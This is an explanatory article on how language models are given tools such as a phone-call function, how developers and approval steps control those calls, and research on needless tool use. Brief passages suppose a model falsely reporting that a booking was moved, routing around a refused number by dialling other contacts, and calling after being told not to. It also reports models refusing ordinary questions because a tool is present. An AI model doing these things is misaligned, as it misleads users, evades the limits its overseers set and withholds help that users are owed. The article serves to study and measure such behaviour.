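# Whether AI Systems Use the Tools They Are Given, and How Much Control They Have over That Use

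## What it means to give a language model a phone

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot make a phone call on its own. Developers can give it tools, which are functions, such as placing a call or searching the web, that the model can ask other software to run. Suppose a developer offers a model a single tool, `place_call(number, purpose)`, and a user asks the model to move Friday's dinner booking from seven o'clock to eight. The model may write a request to call the restaurant. It may instead ask for the number, suggest that the user call, or say that the booking has been moved when no call was made. Determining whether AI systems use the tools they are given means finding out how often each of these replies appears and who besides the model influences which one it gives.

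"Control" can mean the model's ability to use the phone or leave it alone, or people's ability to limit what the model can do with it. Arguments about AI systems often switch between these senses. Both kinds of control can be present, as when a model that chooses its calls well has a phone line that reaches only one restaurant, but either can exist without the other.

### From a request to a ringing phone

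The developer begins by describing the tool. The description has a name, some words on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, software inserts these definitions into the system message (the instructions that stand ahead of the conversation) in a syntax that the model met in training. For gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI has published the exact format. Written out that way, the phone looks like this:

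```
namespace functions {

// Places a phone call and returns a transcript.
type place_call = (_: {
// The number to dial, with country code
number: string,
// What the call should achieve
purpose: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

The lines that begin with two slashes hold the descriptions. The model receives no other information about the phone, such as dialling code, account details or the price per minute, unless the developer writes it in. The same is true of the Claude models. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude receives only the schema that developers provide and the result they return.

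So the wording of the description matters a lot. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when not to use it. The description above is poor by that standard, because it doesn't specify whether the model should call without checking first or what the tool returns if nobody answers. If a developer adds "use only after the user has confirmed the new time", the same model will probably behave differently.

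The text around the description matters too. When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic's system adds a prompt telling the model that it has tools for answering the user's question. Anthropic states that it designed this prompt to instruct the model to use them. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the prompt adds 286 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for Claude Opus 5.5, not counting the developer's own descriptions. A model with a phone therefore always reads slightly different text from a model without one, even if the conversation is identical.

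Now the user's request arrives. A gpt-oss model might first write a line of reasoning to the effect that it needs to ring the restaurant. Next it writes a header that names `place_call` as the recipient, and then the inputs:

```
{"number": "+1 212 555 0142",
 "purpose": "Move Friday's table for four from 7 pm to 8 pm"}
```

A special marker after the closing brace signals a tool call. When it appears, the surrounding software stops the model's text generation. This software is the program that shows the model its tools, runs or blocks its calls, and decides when the model runs.

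At this point the model has finished its work, but the software still has to read the inputs, check them and dial. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* leave it to developers to run functions, too. The software, or whichever phone-calling product the developer has bought, also determines what voice the restaurant hears.

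Suppose the transcript shows that eight o'clock is full, but the restaurant can offer half past eight, or a quarter past nine on the terrace. The software adds the transcript to the earlier text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model could write a second call to accept half past eight, go back to the user, or ring a different restaurant if it has another number. Google gives another example of one result leading to the next call. A user asks the model to set the thermostat to 20°C if London is warmer than that and to 18°C otherwise. The model calls a weather tool, gets 25°C, and calls the thermostat tool with 20. The user wrote that rule in advance, but nobody gave the model a rule for what to do if eight o'clock was full.

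The loop repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it. An agent is a language model that runs in such a loop, where the result of one action informs its choice of the next. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its programming product, the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats these steps until it has completed the task.

### What makes a call likely

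A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. These tokens can form a tool call, so if C is all the text given to the model so far, there is some probability p(C) that its reply will contain a call. If an experimenter runs the model on the same C a hundred times and 37 of the replies contain at least one tool call, the call rate is 37%, which is an estimate of p(C).

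When developers write that a model "decides" to call a tool, they are describing this event. The word need not imply deliberation. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and a model may write out a case for or against phoning the restaurant, but that reasoning becomes part of the text and changes the probabilities of what the model writes next.

Training fixes the function p. The instructions, the tool's description and the conversation make up C, and developers can influence all of them. Anthropic's sample instructions include "Use the tools to investigate before responding", which raises tool use, and "Always call a tool first before responding", which raises it further. A line asking Claude to use its judgement keeps calls rarer. Anthropic reports that by default Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the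 conversation, and answers directly when the question concerns stable knowledge or the user is only chatting. If the user had pasted in an email from the restaurant confirming eight o'clock, there would be little reason to call, and the probability of a call would probably be much lower.

The probability that a model uses `place_call` also depends on the other tools on the list. If an online booking tool is added, some of that probability should move to it. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list.

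The model also relies on the conversation for a tool's inputs, and Anthropic warns that it may guess one that is missing. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, a model from the Claude Sonnet line might fill in New York, while one from the Claude Opus line is much more likely to ask. Guessing hardly matters with a weather tool, but a model that guesses a phone number calls a stranger, and that call would count the same as any other in a call rate.

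Training has changed the most over time. OpenAI trained a research model, WebGPT, to use a text-based web browser in 2021, and Google trained its LaMDA model to call a search engine, a calculator and a translator soon after. The practice spread to general-purpose models from about 2023. A cheaper method, popular in the same period, was to put a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to copy, such as writing "Calculate(1 + 2)" where it needed a sum. Jacovi (2024), in *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, reported on more than 340 experiments with this method at Google Research, using models such as GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM. In almost all settings of the question-answering tests, the models did no better with tools than without. Tools also didn't help with rare names or difficult sums, where one would expect a search engine or a calculator to be useful, and some methods cost up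 to ten times as much as using no tools. Jacovi saw more promise in training models to use tools, which had by then become common, and gave GPT-4, Gemini and Command-R as examples.

That training now covers particular tools. Anthropic publishes its own tool definitions for common jobs such as running shell commands and editing files. It has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories (full records of a task, including tool calls) that use these same definitions, and it reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a Python tool and a web browser. If training rewards finished tasks, and the model finishes them by calling tools, then training also rewards the calls, quite possibly including unnecessary ones.

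A custom `place_call` tool is not among these trained-in tools, so the model relies on a general habit of reading a tool's description and writing a matching tool call. It learned this habit largely on files, code and web pages, and the documentation is not enough to determine how well it carries over to phoning people.

### Who holds which part of the control

A language model has to be started by something, which in a chat is the user's message but can also be a clock or an event. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced automations that a developer sets up once and that run without a laptop being open. Anthropic lists three triggers: a schedule (such as hourly, nightly or weekly), a request from another program, and an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a proposed change to a project.

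OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has a timer called a "heartbeat" that runs its model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of account, so that the model can raise anything that needs attention. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in the company's agent, Hermes. Once the interval has passed and the session is idle, the software inserts a stored prompt as an ordinary user message, which looks to the model as if the user had just typed it. If the prompt asks the model to look over the week's bookings, and the model phones the restaurant on a Tuesday morning, nobody specifically asked for that call, though in a sense the user asked for it when they set the timer.

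A rate of needless calls that seems negligible in a chat window can also matter when a timer starts the model day and night. Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes a needless call on one run in a thousand. At one run every 30 minutes, it runs 1,440 times in thirty days. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one needless call in that time is 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76%. Real runs resemble one another, so independence is a doubtful assumption, and the true chance could be far from 76%.

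A setting in the software's request to the model determines how much control the model has over its tool use. The three developers offer similar options under different names.

| What the setting does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids tool calls | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |
| Leaves the choice to the model | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` or `VALIDATED` |
| Requires a call, to any tool on offer | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
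| Requires a call to one named tool | forced function | `tool` | `ANY`, with one permitted name |

A model's discretion is the freedom its settings leave it to call a tool, choose another or call none. When a developer supplies tools and changes nothing else, all three companies leave the choice to the model. Google's default is `VALIDATED` when the developer combines several kinds of tool, which leaves the same choice but ensures that any call fits the schema. OpenAI and Google also let the developer limit the choice to a subset of the tools. If the developer requires a call, the model must make one even when none is needed. The booking model has only one tool, so if a call is required on every turn, the model will place a phone call on behalf of a user who writes "thanks, we had a lovely evening".

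According to Anthropic, its system forces a tool call by writing the opening of the model's reply, so that the reply has to continue as a tool call. The model cannot write an explanation before the call, and it skips its usual written thinking.

The newest Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, no longer let developers force a tool call and return an error if they try. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists `auto` and `none` as the only settings that work on those two models. It also states that thinking is always on and that developers may not write the start of a reply, which probably explains the restriction. Developers can still prevent these models from making a call, but they can only request one in words, and the model may not comply.

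OpenAI offers `none`, the setting that forbids calls, as a way to imitate a request without tools, and Google treats its version as equivalent to one. In the token counts that Anthropic publishes for billing, however, a request to Claude Opus 5.5 that lists a tool and sets `none` carries the same 286 extra tokens as a request that sets `auto`. The model apparently still reads about the tool it cannot use. A test of what a tool's mere presence does therefore needs a comparison request that lists no tools.

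If the model does write a call, the software can hold it at an approval step until a person agrees to it. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, describes its tools as "model-controlled" but says a person should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user, so an application that makes calls without asking can still comply.

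The protocol also recommends showing the user the inputs before a call goes out. A user who sees only "Allow phone call?" can judge whether a call is a good idea, but needs to see the number and the purpose to catch a wrong digit or a wrong day. Approval rates in usage records offer some evidence of whether people look before they agree.

The Model Context Protocol is stricter about hard limits, which hold whether or not anybody is looking. It says that servers providing tools must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. For the booking model, this might mean a list of permitted numbers, a maximum of three calls a day and no dialling after ten at night. Developers can go further and remove an input altogether. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in anything their software already has. If the booking record contains the restaurant's number, the tool can be reduced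 to `place_call(purpose)`, and the software can add the number. The model then cannot dial a stranger, by mistake or otherwise, because the tool has no input for a number.

Sometimes the surrounding software belongs to the company that made the model. Anthropic runs tools such as web search on its own machines, and a single request can set off several searches before the developer sees any result. If the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds, it pauses, and the developer has to send the conversation back to continue it.

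A limit on which numbers the model can call may also lead it to try other numbers. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct the inputs and try again. This is sensible when the number lacks a country code. But when the software has refused a number on purpose, the model might respond by calling the restaurant's other branch, or the owner's mobile if that number is in the text.

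### What follows from the design alone

No experiment is needed to conclude that a model cannot call anyone unless something runs it. Between runs it computes nothing, so it cannot keep track of how close Friday is. When an agent appears to have called "on its own", something triggered the run, and the useful questions are who set that trigger and what text it gave the model.

A model's call rate can be evidence of how it tends to behave only when the settings let it choose whether to call. If the developer requires `place_call`, the rate is 100% even for a model that almost never calls anyone when it has the choice. Similarly, zero calls under `none` are not evidence of restraint, because the model could not have called.

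A blocked call is still an attempt. If the model writes a call to a restaurant at midnight and the software refuses to dial, the model has written the same text that would have made the phone ring at noon. Someone studying how models behave should count that attempt, because a record of only completed calls makes a model under strict limits look more restrained than it is. Someone studying harm to restaurants should leave it out, because the restaurant's phone never rang.

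What a language model says about a phone call is separate output from the tool call that places it. The user sees a message such as "I've moved your table to eight", while the dialing software acts only on tool calls. The model can produce either without the other, so its account of what it did, or would refuse to do, is weak evidence of how it uses the phone until someone checks it against the record of tool calls.

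### Four questions that evidence can answer

The question "Will it use the phone?" has no single answer, because p(C) can be close to one for one text and close to zero for another. But it can be divided into four questions that we can address with experiments and records.

Tool underuse means not calling a tool for a task the model cannot do reliably without it. For example, if a restaurant changes bookings only by phone, a model that is asked to change a booking and writes a reply instead of calling has failed, however good the reply is. To measure underuse, the experimenter has to establish what each model can do unaided, because this differs from one model to the next.

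Tool overuse means calling a tool for a task the model could have done correctly without it. An example would be a model that phones a restaurant to find out what "prix fixe" means when a user asks. Anthropic tells developers that general-knowledge questions, translation and summaries do not need a tool, and that the extra round trip can take longer than the task itself. Unlike a calculator, a phone also takes up the time of the person who answers.

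An availability effect is a change in a model's behaviour caused by offering it a tool, whether or not the model calls it. If two copies of a model receive the same conversation but only one has `place_call` on its tool list, the copy without it may offer to draft an email to the restaurant. The other may not offer a draft, or may answer more curtly or be firmer about what the user should do, all without placing a call. The two copies read different text, so some effect would not be surprising, but its size and direction can't be predicted from the design.

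A model may still try to make a call it has been told not to make. The user may write "don't ring them after all", the developer's instructions may rule out calls to restaurants, or a person may refuse the call at the approval step and the model may then get another turn. In each case, as long as the setting is `auto`, the model can still write the call, and whether it does depends on its training and the text it is given. People set the limit when they give an instruction, but it works only if the model follows it. Switching the setting to `none` prevents the call regardless of what the model would otherwise have written.

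## Experiments that offer a tool the task does not need

Tool overuse is fairly easy to study in a laboratory. The experimenter gives the model a tool and a question it can already answer without it, then records whether the model uses the tool. Most published experiments have used calculators, Python interpreters and lookup services, so the rates of tool use they report may not apply to a tool that alerts a person by phone.

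Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, defined a rate for overuse. Let Q be all the questions in a test and P the questions that the model answers correctly without tools, so that α = |P|/|Q| is its unaided accuracy. The experimenter then offers a tool, and β is the share of the questions in P on which the model calls it at least once. The tool overuse rate is

O = α · β

The overuse rate is a share of all questions, so it is easy to misread. If a model can solve 80 of 100 problems without the tool and calls it on 40 of those 80, its overuse rate is 40%, even though it made needless calls on half of the problems it could have solved alone.

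On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Qian and colleagues offered a Python tool and found overuse rates of 66.20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.25% for Mistral-7B. On MATH, a harder set, the rates were 35.59% and 12.47%. Mistral's rate on MATH was low mostly because it could solve only about 17% of the problems without the tool. Dividing its overuse rate by that accuracy gives a β of roughly 72%, compared with about 60% on GSM8K.

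The models made these calls even though the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge where possible and to "use external tools only when necessary". Qian and colleagues gave a similar instruction to XAgent and AgentGPT, two early agent programs built on OpenAI's models, along with 50 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had already solved without tools. XAgent ran code 7 times and used its file system 35 times, sometimes to save results it didn't need. AgentGPT called its code tool 16 times. Both took about ten times as long as the model alone.

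Even then, models differed a lot. Given tools on the MATH problems, GPT-4o made 0.27 tool calls per problem and scored about the same as it had without them. GPT-4o-mini made 2.55 calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 54.5%. Both models date from 2024, but it is not clear that stronger models avoid the problem.

### Needless calls in stronger models

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model first answered every maths problem eight times without tools. Problems it got right at least half the time counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. Each model then tried the same problems with a Python interpreter it could use or ignore.

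On GSM8K, the six leading models called tools almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones, averaging 0.53 and 0.58 calls per problem. If they called tools according to need, the difference would be much larger. The models varied widely on simple problems, with DeepSeek-V3.2 making nearly one call per problem and GPT-5.2 making one per ten problems.

The leading models also seemed to get worse at problems they could already solve when they had the interpreter. Their accuracy on simple problems fell from 93.2% to 86.4%, while on complex problems it rose from 16.4% to 46.0%. Some of this pattern would appear even with a useless tool. Zeng and colleagues seem to have used the same unaided runs both to sort the problems and as the baseline, so the simple group includes some problems that a model solved by luck, and a second attempt would go worse with or without Python. Pooling the two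 groups removes this bias and leaves a smaller loss, from about 95.3% to 91.5% for GPT-5.2 and from about 85.2% to 83.0% for Gemini 3. Claude Haiku 4.5's result is hard to believe, because only 360 of its 1,319 problems were classed as simple. That is far too few for a model of its generation on school maths, and probably points to a fault in how the test collected its answers.

GPT-5.2 lost more than four percentage points on simple problems while making only 0.10 calls per problem. For the calls alone to explain that loss, calling the tool would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one in more than four in ten of the runs with a call. This could have happened, but so large a loss with so few calls is also what one would expect if the tool's presence caused some of the loss.

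### What training rewards

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for overuse. The first, which they call a "knowledge epistemic illusion", is that models misjudge what they know. They drew 1,024 unaided answers to each problem, used the share of correct answers to measure how reliably the model could solve it, and compared this with the number of tool calls. Models did not make fewer calls on problems they could solve more reliably. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved unaided more than 90% of the time. On problems that they almost never solved, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call.

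The experiment recorded only answers and calls, however. A model that called Python out of habit, without estimating its own knowledge, could produce the same flat curve as one that misjudged its knowledge, and only measurements inside models can help tell them apart. Zeng and colleagues then trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over solutions with many. After this training, ReTool-32B, which other researchers had already trained to use Python, made 82.8% fewer calls and was about three points more accurate. The training would work equally well against a habit or a misjudgement, so its success doesn't show which one caused the extra calls.

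The second explanation has better support. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward R, that using the tool adds a cost ΔC, and that λ sets how heavily training counts the cost. Calling the tool pays only if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) · ΔC

Many developers train models on maths with a reward that depends only on the final answer. This makes λ zero, and therefore the right-hand side too, so any improvement justifies a call. If a model solves a kind of sum 97% of the time alone and 98% of the time with a calculator, its best policy under such a reward is to use the calculator every time. If a correct answer instead adds 1 to the reward and each call subtracts 0.05, the expected gain of 0.01 is smaller than the penalty, so the model's best policy is to work without the calculator.

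When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths and rewarded only correct answers, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call. Across three maths tests, the average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and accuracy fell by about one point. For a model with 32 billion parameters, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by about one point.

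Rewarding correct answers can also make a model call tools less often. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found this in *Diversity Over Frequency*, using the same training algorithm. They started with Mini-o3, a model that answers questions about images and had already learned to zoom in on parts of them. They then trained it on spatial reasoning, such as working out which of two objects a man in a photograph is facing. Early in training, Mini-o3 zoomed in during about 20% of its attempts. After 80 training steps, it did so in about 2%, and its accuracy had risen from 54.5% before training to 59.2%.

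Zeng and colleagues' inequality is consistent with both results. With λ at zero, a model gains from calling a tool only if the tool improves its chance of success. Python does so on competition maths, but zooming in on a face may not help much in judging where a pram stands. Kim and colleagues suspect that training also favours shorter attempts, which would discourage zooming because it adds steps. They used a training method meant to reduce that preference, but the zooming still disappeared, so the cause remains uncertain.

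They also varied the rules of training:

| Training | Attempts that used the tool, by the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Extra push towards varied attempts | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Tool banned, with the same push | 0% | 57.8% |

Encouraging variety kept the model from settling too early on one way of writing and zooming. This helped only when the tool was available, so the model seems to have learned something from its early zooms that it kept after it stopped zooming. The gap of about one point between the first two rows is too small to prove this, but the five-point gap between the last two rows is more convincing. Kim and colleagues saw the same trends in call rates and the same ranking of methods when they trained a different model with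 different tools on questions about medical images.

A high rate of tool calls seems to reflect what a developer's training has rewarded, and different training can raise or lower it. Mini-o3 had learned to zoom in, but it nearly stopped within 80 training steps when zooming brought little reward. When training included a bonus for zooming, it zoomed in every time. These results count against the idea that language models have a fixed tendency to use whatever tools they are given.

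### When no tool on the list is any use

A model given a maths problem always has some reason to use a calculator. A stricter test offers only tools that cannot help, so any call is a mistake. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark for tool calling, includes such a test. Zeng and colleagues report that leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open-source models in 62.5%.

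The score depends heavily on which unneeded tools the experimenter picks. Suppose the only tool phones a particular restaurant, and its inputs are a name, a day and a time. A request for a poem contains nothing that fits the tool, but a request to move a dentist's appointment supplies all three inputs, so the model could fill in the whole form and call the restaurant instead of the dentist.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, built 5,050 cases of the second sort. In one, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only tool checks Nintendo Switch prices. They tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and recorded whether the marker that opens a tool call was the most likely start of the reply. When they paired requests and tools at random, this happened in at most 0.16% of cases. When the details of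 the request fitted the tool's inputs, it happened in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases across the models. Adding more inputs that the request could fill raised the highest rate to 90.4%.

To check that the wrong calls happened because the tool's inputs fit the request, Liu and colleagues replaced one matching input with one that the request could not fill. Wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. A tester who pairs requests and tools at random could therefore conclude that a model almost never misuses tools, even if it often does when the inputs fit. The five models are small, and the three Qwen3 models ran without their usual written reasoning in the main tests, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the largest models.

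Soni's *ToolFailBench*, by contrast, found little needless tool use in most models. It tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, 250 of which needed no tool. Most of the models called a tool on at most 1.61% of these 250 tasks and handled more than 95% of them correctly. The exceptions were the Llama-3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter version called a tool on 77.73% of these tasks and handled only 8.91% correctly, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of almost the same size, handled 98.00% correctly.

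Another weakness of irrelevant-tool tests is that they don't measure whether the user gets an answer. On the Berkeley test, any reply without a tool call passes, whether the model answers the question or only explains that its tools are unsuitable.

### The same question with and without the tool

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers as well as their tool calls. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. The first question in a pair needs the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" for a weather lookup. The second is on the same subject but outside what the tool can do, and it has a single correct answer that the model should already know. For the weather lookup, one such question is which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. A currency converter comes with a question about the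 currency code for the euro, and a translation tool with one about the language people speak in France.

Six models answered the second kind of question under three conditions: with no tool, with the unneeded tool available, and with the tool available after the model had used it in the same conversation to answer the first question of the pair. Each question had the same wording in all three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, judged whether each answer was correct.

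Without a tool, the models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly. With an unneeded tool on offer, they answered 63.5%. The average conceals very different behaviour, as three of the models show:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the unneeded tool on offer | Call rate with the unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
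| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite called the tool in 39 of 500 trials, but when the tool was available it missed 380 questions that it had answered correctly without the tool. Even if all 39 calls spoiled an answer, the other 341 losses occurred in trials where Flash-Lite never called the tool. So most of the loss must come from the tool's presence, which is a very large availability effect in the strict sense.

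Grok called the tool in 80 trials where it was no help and still answered every question correctly, so a needless call doesn't have to lead to a wrong answer. Llama called the tool in 380 trials and its correct answers fell by 289, so its calls could account for the entire loss. It may have gone wrong after the call, because when a question did need the tool, Llama called it every time but answered correctly in only 35.0% of trials. A fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, called the tool in only 2.4% of trials, and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.8% to 94.6%.

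Using a tool and being changed by its presence can therefore each occur without the other. An experimenter who counted only calls would rank Flash-Lite well ahead of Grok. Flash-Lite would pass an irrelevant-tool test more than 92% of the time, but it would answer fewer than one question in four correctly.

Flash-Lite's replies give some idea of what went wrong. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. When it was offered the weather lookup, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A booking model with the same fault, asked what "prix fixe" means, would reply that it can only make phone calls, without answering the question or phoning the restaurant.

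Paturi and colleagues think that such models treat the tool as a limit on what they may answer. The results by subject fit this explanation, since accuracy fell most when the question was close to the tool's function, as when a model had a tool for definite integrals and was asked for an indefinite one. The typical model answered 37% of those questions correctly, compared with 91% of the questions about units of measurement. In every subject, at least one model answered all 50 questions correctly.

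#### After an earlier call

Using the tool properly beforehand helped some models answer more often, but not all. Llama's answer rate rose from 38.0% to 65.2% and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 39.0%, while the other two Gemini models did slightly worse. The six models had lost 1,056 answers when the tool was first added. After the earlier call, they recovered 410 of these but lost another 232.

Some of this movement is probably chance. Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, and a model that answers a question correctly half the time will often switch between right and wrong by chance alone. The large changes in the overall rates are reliable, since the sampling error on 500 questions is about two percentage points, but the individual gains and losses are less so. The effect on calls was more consistent. All six models made fewer needless calls after a proper one, and Grok's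 call rate fell from 16.0% to 2.8%.

#### A short instruction and its cost

Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the system prompt. It tells the model that tools are optional, that "their availability does not limit your general knowledge", and that it should call one only when a question requires it and otherwise answer directly. With the unneeded tool still available, the share of correct answers rose by 45.6 percentage points for Llama, 41.0 for Flash-Lite, 34.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average over the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, which recovers about 70% of the loss.

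The instruction also made some models worse at questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS called it on 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, even though it called the tool as often as before. Paturi and colleagues describe this as a trade between two kinds of failure, but Llama and Flash-Lite improved on both. On questions that needed the tool, Llama's correct answers rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and Flash-Lite's from 78.8% to 95.8%.

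#### Whether the prompts narrowed the model's role

Flash-Lite may have replied as it did about the anemometer simply because it was following instructions, if the system prompt said something like "You are a weather assistant". Paturi and colleagues state that they told the models neither to use nor to avoid the tool. However, they do not print the system prompts or tool descriptions, which they plan to release with their code, so readers cannot rule out from the paper alone that the wording narrowed the model's role.

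The design gives some evidence against a narrowing system prompt as the cause. The two main conditions reportedly differed only in whether the tool was available, so such a prompt should have been present in both, yet Flash-Lite answered almost everything without the tool. The tool's description is a more likely cause because it appears only when the tool does. The company that runs a model may also insert its own text along with the tools, as Anthropic does for Claude. But all six models received the same descriptions and two of them lost almost nothing, so the wording, whatever it was, stopped only some models from answering.

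### The cost of the tool format

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much accuracy a model loses because of the longer prompt and strict format of tool calling. They called this loss a "tool-use tax". They added relevant-sounding but unhelpful sentences to GSM8K problems and tested three models in four steps. The figures show the percentage of correct answers.

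| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning, no tool | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Prompt in the style of tool calling, still no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls that return a dummy result | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Tool calls to a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

All three models did best with no tool and no tool format. The large drop in the third row may be due to the instructions. The prompt for the working calculator tells the model to use it for all arithmetic and adds "do NOT compute in your head". If the dummy condition used the same instructions, a model that followed them had no permitted way to get the right number. The last two rows therefore measure tool use that the experimenters required, and are weak evidence of what the models would have chosen.

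The second row is the better measure of the format's own effect. In that row, the format lowered scores by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.0 for GPT-4.1-mini and 12.8 for Qwen3-32B. The losses did not depend on the distracting sentences, since the three models also lost 5.2, 5.0 and 14.0 points on the original problems. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the format lowered scores by 0.2 to 3.9 points. So the format can do some harm with no tool behind it, but far less than the 76 points Flash-Lite lost.

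Zhang and colleagues also looked at the GSM8K problems that a model got right when the calculator returned real results and wrong when it returned dummy ones. The models could already solve between 89.6% and 95.4% of these problems by ordinary reasoning, so the calculator was mostly correcting errors that the tool-calling procedure had caused.

### How old the models are

Paturi and colleagues' paper dates from September 2026, but the models they tested are older. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024 and the others came out during 2025. Zhang and colleagues used models from the spring of 2025. Leaving aside the full list of 19 models in Soni's comparison, the newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.2, which Zeng and colleagues tested and which is now about a year old. None of the experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

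Newer models may do better. Of the six models Paturi and colleagues tested, the newest, Grok 4.1 Fast, was the only one that lost no answers, while the oldest, the Llama model, lost more than half. But a model's maker seems to matter at least as much as its release date. Llama models called tools needlessly at high rates in all four studies that tested them. Two of those studies used different tasks and tools but found similar rates for a 70-billion-parameter version, 76% and 78%. GPT-OSS 20B is much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro and only slightly newer, yet it kept nearly all its answers while Gemini lost a third.

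## Experiments that compare what a model needs, what it registers and what it does

Whether a task needs a tool usually depends on the model. If one model reliably multiplies 504 by 61 without a calculator and another doesn't, only the second needs the calculator. A fixed list of questions that "need a calculator" would therefore be wrong for one of them.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each model every question ten times without tools. They counted the tool as unnecessary for that model if all ten answers were right, and as needed otherwise. They then offered the model the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The test used 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA with a search tool. The main experiments covered two Qwen3 models and two Llama models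 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The ten-run rule is strict. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing all ten runs, so about 40% of such questions count as needing a tool. Almost none would under Zeng and colleagues' looser rule, which required only half of a model's attempts to be right. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a calculator rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen. There is a fair argument for a strict rule, since someone adding up invoices wants the total to be right every time.

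### How closely calls follow need

Cheng and colleagues report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the model either skipped a tool it needed or called one it didn't. On arithmetic, the best of the four models had a rate of 26.5% and the worst 54.0%. On the factual questions, the rates lay between 30.8% and 41.8%. Their counts also give a more useful pair of numbers, the call rate when the model needed the tool and the call rate when it didn't:

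| Model | Arithmetic, needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator in 438 of the 578 cases where it needed help and in 1,526 of the 3,422 where it didn't. Its calls followed its need to some extent, but more than three quarters of them were unnecessary because it rarely needed help. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator in 526 of the 2,085 cases where it needed help and in 600 of the 1,915 where it didn't, so its calls on arithmetic did not track its need at all.

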